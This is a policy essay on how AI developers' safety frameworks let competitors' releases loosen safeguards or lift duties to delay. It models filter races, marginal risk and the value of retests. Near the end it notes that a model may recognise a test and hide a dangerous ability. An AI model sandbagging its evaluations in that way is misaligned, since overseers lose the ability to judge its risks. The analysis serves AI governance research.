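Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions when it doesn't invoke the clause. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This means looking at rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds and at what is publicly known about their safeguards. The clause's four conditions don't apply to this step. If the group thought the world was already exposed to a danger, it might accept somewhat weaker safeguards, and OpenAI would not have to announce that it had lowered its standard. OpenAI does promise to publish its reasons for releasing major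 models, and those might include the comparison with rivals.

OpenAI judges how dangerous a model is in biology by how much it helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, before modern chatbots. A rival's release therefore does not make an OpenAI model less likely to count as dangerous. If ten other companies released models that could help a novice make a known weapon, an OpenAI model with the same ability would still be rated High.

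The framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI expected to revise it before any of its models reached Critical. OpenAI was still using the 2025 definition of Critical cyber ability when it warned about Astra, and it did not cite the competitor clause in the August announcement. Anthropic had already released a model with striking cyber abilities, but with strong filters, so that release would not clearly have met the first condition.

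### Anthropic's earlier promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy generally required the company to hold back dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, however close its competitors were. A footnote allowed an exception. If another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this put the world at serious risk, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because its models would add little to the danger. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

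That footnote was close to OpenAI's clause, although Anthropic did not promise to remain more protective than the rival. Version 3.0 turned the arrangement round. Under the old policy Anthropic had to delay unless an exception applied, and now it has to delay only if one of two conditions applies. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member contrasts the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". (Anthropic's main reason was that a company pausing alone might leave less careful ones in front.)

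### Appendix A

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic's policy page still listed it as current on 2 December. Its Appendix A contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

If Anthropic has developed a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release until it can.

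Anthropic also commits to matching or exceeding its competitors' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell, and to delaying until it does. This commitment applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

The remaining commitment can make Anthropic do more because of a rival. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it. Anthropic does not promise to delay a model in the meantime.

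Anthropic's commitment to delay when it is in the lead is easier to end than to start. It begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a comparable model, and it ends once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic does not define "soon" or "significant". A credible report that a rival had nearly finished a comparable model might be enough to end the commitment, even if the rival had not released anything.

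### Which models does Appendix A cover?

A model is "highly capable" only if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a concern about biological weapons, like the one over Claude Opus 4, would not by itself trigger either commitment to delay. Anthropic's current policy has four capability thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and one for automated research. None covers cyber abilities, which were the reason Anthropic held back its Mythos-class models.

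Anthropic's plans to guard against AI help with biological weapons do not depend on what rivals do. For known weapons, it will keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3, including classifiers no weaker than its first Constitutional Classifiers. For novel weapons, it plans to extend equally strong protections to more kinds of use. However, it does not promise to meet the stricter standards it recommends to the whole industry.

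Anthropic meets the research threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if the pace of AI progress doubles, the doubling plausibly comes in large part from automation, and it seems likely to lead to even faster progress. For example, if computing power and efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, the overall improvement is ninefold. At twice that pace, a year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold improvement.

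That is hard to measure because Anthropic has to compare the actual pace with the pace if AI had contributed little to the research, which nobody can observe. In February, under an older definition, Anthropic said that ruling out the threshold required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It revised the definition in April and again in July. After the July revision, a steady or slowing pace would not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help.

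Outside reviewers also considered it a close call whether Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed it. Zinner's newsletter article *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports METR's calculation that the figures in the unredacted report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under the doubling that the threshold requires. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

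On 9 November, Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The next day, it told prospective investors that the company had met the threshold. In the filing, which Zinner quotes, Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

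Those two statements are compatible, but they leave the status of Appendix A unclear. The commitments to delay apply to particular models, and Anthropic doesn't count Mythos 5.2 as highly capable. But the commitments also cover a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which could describe the next generation. The company named no model or date in the filing and said it was still working out the implications.

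### The case that Appendix A leaves open

Even if Anthropic has a highly capable model, it has no duty to delay if a competitor is close behind and that competitor, or any other with such a model, cannot show that its risks are contained. Anthropic also has no duty to delay if it doesn't know how careful the others are, because both commitments require positive evidence. It concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

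This open case may well be the usual one. Amodei estimates that the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic would seldom have clear evidence that nobody else was close. It would also need strong evidence about every leading competitor, including any Chinese developer that catches up, and it could lack that evidence if even one company refused to share its safety case.

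Anthropic may still pause in such a case. After readers found the first wording ambiguous, Anthropic issued version 3.1 in April 2026 to make clear that it could still stop development whenever it thought appropriate. It described this as a clarification, not a change. Under the current wording, which goes slightly further than permission, Anthropic "would strongly consider" pausing development or release to make its models safer, even outside the cases in the appendix.

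The company has since used that freedom to pause the general release of new models. Amodei presented this and its other recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, not as duties under Appendix A. He also wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". That promise does not depend on what competitors do, but it appears in an essay, not in the policy.

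If Anthropic goes ahead instead, it may have to explain how its competitors affected the decision. The duty arises when it judges that AI systems like its own are imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies continuing partly by marginal risk, the risk its own models add to what others have already created. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must then describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
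- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve. OpenAI does not require comparable extra approval to use its clause. Anthropic has to explain why the benefits justify the risk, but it has no rule that its safeguards must stay ahead of the careless rival's, and it does not have to show that going ahead leaves the overall risk about the same.

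The explanation may also come late, because Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, with some passages removed. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, but the rules on marginal risk apply to the full reports.

### What the other developers have written

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, since revised, recommended some measures for the whole industry because they would protect society only if all relevant developers applied them. It added that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar rules. This clause was broader than OpenAI's. It could justify never adopting a safeguard as well as lowering one, and it included no test of overall risk and no promise to remain more careful than the least careful company.

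Meta, Microsoft and Amazon took a different approach in the frameworks they published in early 2025. They compared a model with what people could already do without it:

- Meta's most serious category was for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario.
- Microsoft considered how much a model added to existing tools and information, including open-weight models.
- Amazon's threshold for biological and similar weapons required material help beyond other publicly available research or tools.

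If a framework judges a model by how much it adds to what people can already do, a rival's release can mean the model no longer counts as dangerous. Suppose only one developer has a model that can find and exploit software flaws. The developer judges it dangerous because it adds a great deal to what attackers can do. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally good model, the first model adds much less, although its abilities haven't changed. GLM-5.3 came close to having this effect on Mythos. OpenAI avoids the problem in biology by using a baseline from a fixed date. Anthropic does something similar for novel weapons, comparing a model's help with what would be possible in a world that has only the best AI of 2023.

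In August 2025, xAI set a numerical limit for release that does not depend on what rivals do. A model had to answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests on xAI's test, such as those about biological weapons.

| Developer and rule | Trigger | What may change | Limits | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, competitor clause | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | Safeguards required in that area | No meaningful increase in overall risk; must stay more protective than the rival | Public acknowledgement, with information to support the comparison |
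| OpenAI, baseline risk | Rivals have released models above a threshold | The judgement of whether safeguards are sufficient | Safeguards must still "sufficiently minimize" the risk | General reasons for releasing a major model |
| Anthropic, in the lead | A rival catches up, or Anthropic no longer believes its lead is significant | The duty to delay a highly capable model ends | Anthropic may still pause | Applies if it relies on marginal risk |
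| Anthropic, careful competitors | Strong evidence about any one relevant competitor is missing | The duty to delay until it matches them does not apply | Anthropic may still pause | Applies if it relies on marginal risk |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Others do not adopt similar rules | Adoption of the framework's measures | None in the clause | None in the clause |
| Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, early 2025 | Similar abilities become available elsewhere | Whether a model counts as dangerous | Depends on how the company makes the comparison | None attached to the comparison |

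### What the law allows

Even without a competitor clause, a developer can do less by rewriting its framework. Anthropic put five new versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. Its chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text, with a list of the changes, by the day it takes effect. Some changes have had nothing to do with rivals. In 2024, for instance, Anthropic extended the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six after finding that it had finished one round three days late, partly to avoid rushed work.

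California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. The law does not forbid changes that weaken the safeguards, and no official has to approve them. "Our competitors are not doing this" could be an acceptable justification, as long as the developer states it honestly. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, compared with the $340 million a quarter that Anthropic would lose in the earlier example if 2% of its revenue went to rivals.

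Under SB 53, a developer can't dismiss the risk from information its model provides on the grounds that a competitor's chatbot already provides it. The law's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out information that people can already get in much the same form elsewhere, such as from a textbook, but that source can't be another foundation model, the kind of general AI model these companies make.

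New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's approach and takes effect on 1 January 2027. A developer must publish material changes to its framework, with its reasons, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The bill the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final version has no such ban, so a developer that loosens its framework mainly has to disclose the change.

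The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks fall within that level. If they change their framework, they must record why and send the new version to the EU's AI Office within days. The code lets them do less outside testing of a model that is at least as safe as an existing one, but the existing model must have acceptable risks too, so a carelessly released rival would not qualify. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the code in 2025, while xAI signed the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign.

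OpenAI has a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI offers it as its official framework in California and as a summary of its framework in Europe, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers any incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a far lower bar than in the Preparedness Framework. If a model's remaining risk is above acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy it without further safeguards, and it states no exception for what rivals do. Anthropic also deals with SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

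Because the two documents are separate, OpenAI could use the competitor clause in its voluntary framework without amending the one that California obliges it to follow, as long as the model's remaining risk stayed within the latter's limits. Using an existing clause also doesn't change a company's framework, so the 30-day rule might never apply. The company would still have to summarise its risk assessment when it released the model, and SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

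### A rival releases while your model is on hold

Suppose a developer has finished a model that can help novices make a known biological weapon. The developer is holding the model back for six more weeks so that its filter will let through 1% of dangerous requests instead of 5%. In the second week, a rival releases a comparable model whose filter lets through 40%.

Under OpenAI's rules, the developer first has to confirm that the rival's model has reached High and that its filter is weak. The developer can test the filter fairly quickly by sending requests to the model. Determining what the model can do takes longer, and the rival may strengthen the filter in the meantime, which would remove the reason for an adjustment.

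Next, the developer has to estimate how much an early release would add to the overall risk. If an attacker tries each model once and the outcomes are independent, the attacker gets an answer from at least one of them with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*, where *r* is the probability that the rival's model answers and *m* is the probability that the developer's does.

With only the rival's model on sale, that probability is 40%. Releasing the second model with its finished filter would raise it to 40.6%, and releasing it now would raise it to 43%. The unfinished filter therefore adds 2.4 percentage points. Without the rival it would have added four, so the rival's weak filter reduces the harm of releasing early but does not eliminate it. If the rival's filter let through 90%, the unfinished filter would add only 0.4 points. An attacker who can keep trying will probably get an answer from the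 rival's model anyway, and then the second model adds almost no risk.

OpenAI has not defined a "meaningful" increase, so its leaders would have to decide whether 2.4 points is one. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival wouldn't help them much with that decision, since even a filter that let through 30% would satisfy it. If they went ahead, they would have to announce the adjustment and support the claim that their filter was better. They would need to do this carefully, because attackers could use detailed evidence of the rival's weakness to work out which model to use.

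Under Anthropic's rules, the rival's release would change nothing at first. The model is dangerous in biology but not "highly capable", so Appendix A creates no duty to delay that the release could lift. Anthropic would still keep to its plan of maintaining ASL-3 protections. If the 5% filter already met that standard, Anthropic could have released the model before the rival appeared. If the filter fell short, Anthropic would have to finish it, change its policy, or depart from its stated practice and report the departure later.

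The result is different if the delayed model can automate AI research. Suppose Anthropic is clearly ahead and is delaying because it can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. When the rival releases a comparable model, Anthropic loses its clear lead and, with it, the duty to delay. The duty to match careful competitors doesn't apply either, because this rival is careless. Anthropic could resume development and release its model the same day without making it any safer, though it would need approval from its board and the Trust if marginal risk was a major part of its case. It could also keep waiting.

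OpenAI's threshold for halting in this area is higher. Its Critical level for self-improvement requires either an AI that does research better than any human or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A model that only doubled the pace would probably not reach that level. If a model did reach it, OpenAI would have to stop development until it had specified safeguards that met its Critical standard. Unlike Anthropic's duty to halt, OpenAI's would not end automatically when the rival released its model. OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done, show that loosening its own rules added no meaningful risk, and tell the public.

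## Do competitor clauses prevent a race to the bottom or permit one?

No AI developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause. One could have done so without being noticed, since companies explain their decisions in system cards and in risk reports as long as 186 pages. But OpenAI's rules would require it to announce that it was adjusting its safeguards, so if it followed them, its use of the clause should be easy to find.

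OpenAI's known decisions in 2026 favored caution. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in both cyber and biology, and calls their safeguards the company's most robust yet. A month later, OpenAI slowed its work on Astra, even though Anthropic was using its stronger Model 2 heavily in-house. Axios quoted one observer who thought Anthropic would most likely reach human-level AI first if it didn't pause too. OpenAI therefore had a competitive reason to look for an exception, but it instead said it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework.

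Anthropic also seems never to have used the exception in its old policy before removing it in February 2026. It would have to discuss the benefits of its work at the frontier if it relied on marginal risk, but it also has to weigh benefits against risks in every Risk Report. The section on those benefits in one report therefore isn't a sign that Anthropic relied on marginal risk.

Competitor clauses have a short record, and a company can weaken its safeguards more quietly without using one. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI doesn't say how sure it must be that its safeguards work. If OpenAI never set that standard, it could accept weaker safeguards without needing an exception.

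### Why have an exception at all?

If a rival publishes the weights of a dangerous model, anyone can run it without filters. A developer that then holds back an equally dangerous model does little to hinder attackers, who can download the rival's. The developer still loses sales, and its customers go without a useful product. A rule that forced the developer to wait anyway would be hard to defend.

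The argument is weaker if the rival runs the model on its own computers. That rival can later fix its filter or withdraw the model, whereas nobody can recall published weights.

Supporters also think an announced exception is better than a quiet one. When METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, it suggested that companies leave room for flexibility in case others rushed ahead. A company that used this flexibility was supposed to warn its employees, its board and the authorities that its own development was no longer safe.

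GovAI's analysts apply similar reasoning to Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. Anthropic could have kept the commitment and paused when the time came, which would have meant falling behind; kept it and used the escape clause; or dropped it and explained why. The analysts prefer the last option, partly because they already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company won't keep.

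A rigid promise can also affect how a company interprets its tests. Anthropic could make its precautionary finding on Claude Opus 4 without a long pause because it had the safeguards ready, but a similar finding at the next level might have required one. GovAI calls this a perverse incentive not to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has made the same complaint.

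There is little public evidence that the incentive changed any particular result. METR (2026) did find a significant problem in Anthropic's February Risk Report. In a staff survey about automated research, the company had counted one missing answer as a negative one. That may have been an innocent mistake, and the old pause commitment is not an obvious explanation because Anthropic published the report under the new policy. METR recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, which would make a single answer matter less.

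A competitor clause gives the company another judgment it can slant in its own favor. GovAI points out that a company relying on an escape clause has a reason to argue that its model adds little risk, even when it adds a lot. Under its current policy, Anthropic can avoid a duty to delay by concluding that its lead is not significant or that its model is not "highly capable".

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. If a model is obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, he expects the company to act as if it had crossed. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made what seem like good release decisions so far. But he wants companies to honour their thresholds even when a particular result seems not to count, and to make some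 real sacrifices to do so. Otherwise, he thinks, they will always find reasons to make an exception when a release is close.

### The critics, and the charge of a broken promise

OpenAI published its clause in April 2025 and drew criticism within a day. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, said "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, said the clause showed that nothing OpenAI said about safety was "carved in stone" and that competitive pressure governed its decisions.

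Neither man addressed the clause's conditions in his quoted remarks, and the article didn't list them. Marcus's point holds despite the conditions, because OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) object that several companies measured their risk against competitors or made their safeguards depend on what competitors did. If one of these companies lowers its standards, the baseline for the others falls too. They also report the Frontier Model Forum's counterargument that a company with fixed thresholds could be at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards. The paper scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The scores cover what companies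 have written, so a low score doesn't mean that a company's safeguards are weak.

Critics accuse Anthropic of breaking its word. It had presented its policy as a public commitment and put the exception in a footnote. Some critics say that employees repeatedly told them the policy was a commitment the company could not later back out of, and that people made career decisions because of it. Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He also says he has seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom, and that he always expected such a new kind of policy to change a lot.

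Anthropic has a partial defence in the text. As GovAI notes, the footnote made the commitment conditional, and the company did not lower any safeguard it already had in place. But in 2023 the exception applied only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version of the policy broadened it to the form that Anthropic dropped in 2026. Someone who took a job in 2023 because of the original wording therefore has a stronger complaint than someone who read the policy in 2025.

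The loss of trust matters for the race as well as for Anthropic's reputation, because a rival is less likely to delay a model if it doubts that Anthropic would do the same. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return, whereas Anthropic added Risk Reports.

Those reports help only if Anthropic publishes them when it promised to. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos*, another forum post, argues that the company gave its launch partners access to Mythos weeks before it published the analysis its policy required. Anthropic could reply that giving selected partners access isn't a public release.

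### How the standard can fall while careful companies stay stricter

Suppose three companies sell models that could help someone make a weapon. Companies A and B have filters that let through 1% of dangerous requests, and each may loosen its filter as long as it remains a fifth stricter than its laxest rival. Company C has no such rule. Its filter lets through 2%, and it attracts customers by being more permissive.

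In the first round, A and B loosen their filters to 1.6%, a fifth below C's 2%. C has lost most of its selling point, so it moves to 3.2%. A and B can then move to 2.6%, and so on.

| Round | A and B let through | C lets through | Chance that an attacker who tries each model once gets an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0% | 2.0% | 4% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 5.1% | 10% |
| 3 | 4.1% | 8.2% | 16% |
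| 4 | 6.6% | 13.1% | 24% |
| 5 | 10.5% | 21.0% | 37% |

After five rounds, every filter lets through more than ten times as much as it did at the start. A and B have followed their rule throughout, and each can truthfully advertise a stricter filter than C's. If A and B had stayed at 1%, the attacker's chance would have been 23% even with C at 21%, and C would have had less reason to go that far.

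The slide requires a company like C. If all three companies followed the same rule and judged one another correctly, the laxest would have no laxer rival to justify loosening its filter. The other two could loosen theirs to its level but no further. A competitor clause can therefore spread a careless company's standard to careful ones, but it can't lower the lowest standard by itself.

Some of the conditions in the real clauses would stop this slide, and others would not.

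| Condition | Effect on A and B |
|---|---|
| Stay more protective than the rival (OpenAI) | Doesn't stop them, because they comply in every round |
| Confirm what the rival has done (OpenAI) | Doesn't stop them, because C's filter really is weak |
| No meaningful increase in overall risk (OpenAI) | Stops them only if they count the increases from all the rounds together |
| Announce the adjustment (OpenAI) | Stops them only if customers, staff or governments react |
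| Match competitors if all of them are careful (Anthropic) | Doesn't apply, because C is careless |
| Try to match a rival's better safeguard if the cost is similar (Anthropic) | Could pull one back if the other keeps a strict filter, but creates no duty to delay |
| Keep a fixed minimum, whatever rivals do (Anthropic in biology, xAI's limit) | Stops them at the minimum |

OpenAI's condition on overall risk is the most promising of its four, but its effect depends heavily on the baseline used to measure the increase. When A first moves from 1% to 1.6%, it raises the attacker's chance by only about 0.6 percentage points, which its managers could reasonably call insignificant. They could say much the same about the next small step. Between the original position and the latest one, however, the attacker's chance rises from 4% to 37%. OpenAI's clause refers to the effect of "the adjustment",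 which suggests that the company would judge each step separately.

A fixed minimum, such as Anthropic's promise about its biological filters, is more dependable because it doesn't change when a rival's standards do. If A and B adopted a limit like xAI's, of fewer than one dangerous answer in 20, they would have to stop after the third round. C could continue, but A and B would no longer follow.

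So far the real companies have loosened their promises more clearly than their safeguards. Stelling and colleagues found that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, let the company justify a release partly by how little risk it added relative to competitors. The previous version had no such provision. OpenAI had published its clause five months earlier, and Anthropic dropped its pause commitment five months later. The order doesn't prove that any company copied another. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic and OpenAI both put stronger protections on their most capable models, which is the opposite of what the example predicts.

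### False alarms about a rival

A company that wants to use a competitor clause has to evaluate a rival's model. It usually can't switch off the rival's filters, so it may not see the model's full capabilities, and it may know nothing about models the rival uses only internally.

The company can misjudge the rival's model in two ways that would lead it to loosen its own safeguards. It may think a harmless model is dangerous, perhaps because the model gives confident instructions that would fail in a laboratory. Or it may think a good filter is weak because its testers found a gap that the rival closed the next day.

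When OpenAI says it is "treating" a model as High, it may mean only that it can't rule the danger out. A competitor that took this as proof that the model was dangerous could be using a false alarm to justify its own release. It would still have to show that OpenAI's safeguards were weak.

These mistakes matter most when the case for an exception looks strongest. In the earlier example of a developer with an unfinished filter, releasing early added 0.4 percentage points of risk if a dangerous rival model was already answering 90% of harmful requests, but the full four points if the rival's model was harmless. If there is a 30% chance that the developer has misjudged the rival, the expected increase is about 1.5 points, nearly four times the 0.4 points it would have used in its decision.

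Estimation errors can also weaken safeguards, even if no company is careless. Suppose three companies all have filters that let through 2%. Each overestimates its rivals' figure by a quarter, then sets its own filter 10% below that estimate. All three move to 2.25%. If they repeat the mistake, the rate will double after about six rounds, though each company was trying to be stricter than the others. A required margin would help, but OpenAI has not set one. If each company had to stay at least 20% below its estimate, an overestimate of a quarter would not loosen the filters.

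Random errors in judging how weak a rival's safeguards are don't cancel out, because only an overestimate of the weakness can wrongly trigger a competitor clause. Such an overestimate becomes more likely as the number of rivals grows. If a company has an independent 20% chance of badly overestimating each rival's weakness, it has a 49% chance of doing so for at least one of three.

The company also has less incentive to double-check an alarming result about a rival's model than one about its own. It loses money from a false alarm about its own model, whereas a false alarm about a rival's would let it release sooner. OpenAI's requirement of rigorous confirmation is a sensible response, but its own staff would do the confirming. Confirmation from an independent evaluator that had tested both models in the same way would be more convincing.

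### When several similar models add up

Marginal risk reasoning compares the world with a company's model to the world without it, and takes everyone else's models as given. Suppose five companies each sell a model that answers 20% of dangerous requests. An attacker who tries all five once has a 67% chance of getting an answer. If any one company withdrew its model, the chance would fall to 59%. Each company can correctly say that its own model adds only 8.2 percentage points. But if all five withdrew, the chance would fall by 67 points, not the 41 points you get by adding the companies' separate figures.

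With ten such companies, the attacker's chance of success rises to 89%, but each company adds less than three percentage points to it. As the number of dangerous models grows, each one looks safer. If attackers keep trying until they succeed, the total risk is close to 100% even though each company's marginal risk is close to zero.

The reasoning still holds for a company that can't influence the others, because withdrawing alone would lower the risk by eight points or less. Anthropic's policy accordingly defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But the other four companies could be using the same argument about that company, in which case none of the risks is unavoidable. A release may also encourage rivals to loosen their safeguards, as in the slide above, and a company that leaves this out will underestimate how much its release adds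 to the risk.

Marginal risk reasoning works best for information that an attacker needs only once. It is a much weaker excuse for other dangers, such as theft of a dangerous model's weights, because every company that stores such weights gives thieves another target. If three companies each have a 5% chance of losing their weights in a year, the chance that at least one does is 14%.

The same is true of models that might cause a catastrophe on their own. If a rival's misaligned model has a 5% chance of causing one, and a second company releases a model with an independent 5% chance, the second model adds 4.75 percentage points to the total risk, almost as much as it would if the rival's model didn't exist. In general, a model with independent risk *m* adds *m*(1 − *r*) when the existing risk is *r*, so the existing risk greatly reduces the added risk only when the harm is already very likely.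 Anthropic's commitments to delay concern models that can automate AI research, where loss of control is one of the main worries, so a rival's carelessness is a poor reason to lift them.

Anthropic promises to say when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to the risk other companies have already created. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up the excuse for such a model as "you should see the other guy". He welcomed the August 2026 Risk Report for covering both absolute and added risk, which lets readers see how much of the case for going ahead depends on competitors. He also found that Anthropic conceded versions of his objections at several points but left its conclusions unchanged.

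## How should a developer weigh a possible false alarm against lost ground?

A developer with an ambiguous test result can compare the cost of a delay with the harm the delay would probably prevent. The comparison needs four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the alarm is true
- *H*, the harm the model would do if the alarm is true and the developer releases it now
- *r*, the share of that harm that rivals' models would cause anyway
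- *C*, the total cost of the delay, including the ground the developer cedes to rivals.

The delay prevents (1 − *r*)*H* if the alarm is true and nothing if it is false, so its expected benefit is *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. The developer should delay if this is more than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is above the break-even chance of *C*/((1 − *r*)*H*).

Suppose *H* is 100, *C* is 8 and *p* is 0.2. These numbers are invented, and the units of *H* and *C* could be billions of dollars or anything else that measures both harm and cost.

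| | No rival has a comparable model (*r* = 0) | Rivals would cause 70% of the harm anyway (*r* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 20 | 6 |
| Cost of the delay | 8 | 8 |
| Net value of the delay | +12 | −2 |
| Break-even chance | 8% | 27% |

The alarm is probably false in both cases. It still justifies a delay in the first, but not in the second.

Doctors use the same reasoning when they can't be sure of a diagnosis. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) describes a rule by which doctors treat a patient if the chance of disease is above the point where treating and not treating have equal expected value. Treating a healthy patient corresponds to delaying a harmless model.

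### A short pause to find out

A developer can also retest its model before deciding, just as a doctor can order a test. In the case with *r* = 0.7, the full delay is worth −2 and immediate release is worth 0. Suppose a perfect retest takes a third as long as the full delay and loses a third as much ground, or 2.67.

The retest has a 20% chance of confirming the danger. The developer then completes the delay, preventing 30 units of harm and losing 8 in total, for a net gain of 22. The alarm has an 80% chance of being false, in which case the developer releases the model after losing 2.67. The retest is therefore worth 0.2 × 22 − 0.8 × 2.67, or about 2.3, so a short, informative pause can be worthwhile even when a long one is not.

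The cost of a delay may not build up evenly, because a model may win its most loyal users in its first days on sale. But this retest would be worth running even if it cost 5.5, more than two-thirds of the cost of the full delay.

Real retests make mistakes. If a retest gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether or not the model is dangerous, its value falls from 2.3 to 1.3. At 80% accuracy it is worth 0.4, and below about 75% the developer would do better to release immediately. The best choice also depends on how likely the alarm was to be true in the first place. For the 90% retest:

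| Chance that the alarm is true | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 14% | Release now |
| 14% to 66% | Retest, then follow the result |
| Above 66% | Complete the full delay without relying on a retest |

A retest can also fail to give an answer. Suppose it uses up a third of the delay and leaves the chance of danger at 20%. Completing the delay would add another 5.3 units of competitive loss and prevent 6 units of expected harm, so the developer should finish it, even though it should not have started the delay in the first place. A retest that is never wrong when it gives an answer is worth starting only if it has at least a 47% chance of giving one. This favours short pauses in response to cyber alarms, which developers can settle much faster than biological ones.

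### Which retest is worth the time?

Kaur (2026) derives a similar rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* from how much worse an unsafe release is than a needless delay, then calculates how much testing the rule requires. Suppose a regulator considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as a needless delay and thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Suppose also that an unsafe model gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts and a safe one to half as many. The regulator would need 915 prompts in a row without a harmful answer before allowing the release. If the unsafe rate were 0.01% and the safe rate still half that, it would need about 92,000.

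A developer in a hurry should therefore look for a test that better separates dangerous models from safe ones, instead of running more prompts. In one of Kaur's illustrations, expert testers report success against 90% of dangerous models but only 10% of safe ones. If they fail, the chance of danger in the running example falls from 20% to less than 3%. If they would report success against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, their failure lowers the chance only to 14%.

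To estimate the first of these success rates, the developer needs a positive control, a model it already knows has the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that companies often build such models but almost never report how reliably their tests detect them. Even with a good control, the estimate can be wrong if the new model recognises the test and hides its ability.

### Harm that cannot be undone

If *H* is a catastrophe, even an unlikely alarm can justify a delay. With *H* at 10,000 and *r* still at 0.7, the break-even chance falls from 27% to 0.27%. A developer following the rule would accept hundreds of false alarms to prevent one disaster. But the conclusion depends mostly on *H*, for which there is very little evidence. Anyone who wants a delay can justify it by choosing a large enough value.

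Losing ground might also lead to a catastrophe, if a careless rival takes the lead. That risk belongs in *C*. At *p* = 0.2, the delay prevents 600 units of expected harm and has ordinary costs of 8, so the benefit would disappear only if the delay raised the chance of a rival causing an equally large catastrophe by almost six percentage points. Anyone who defends early release on these grounds should explain why a delay of weeks would have such a large effect.

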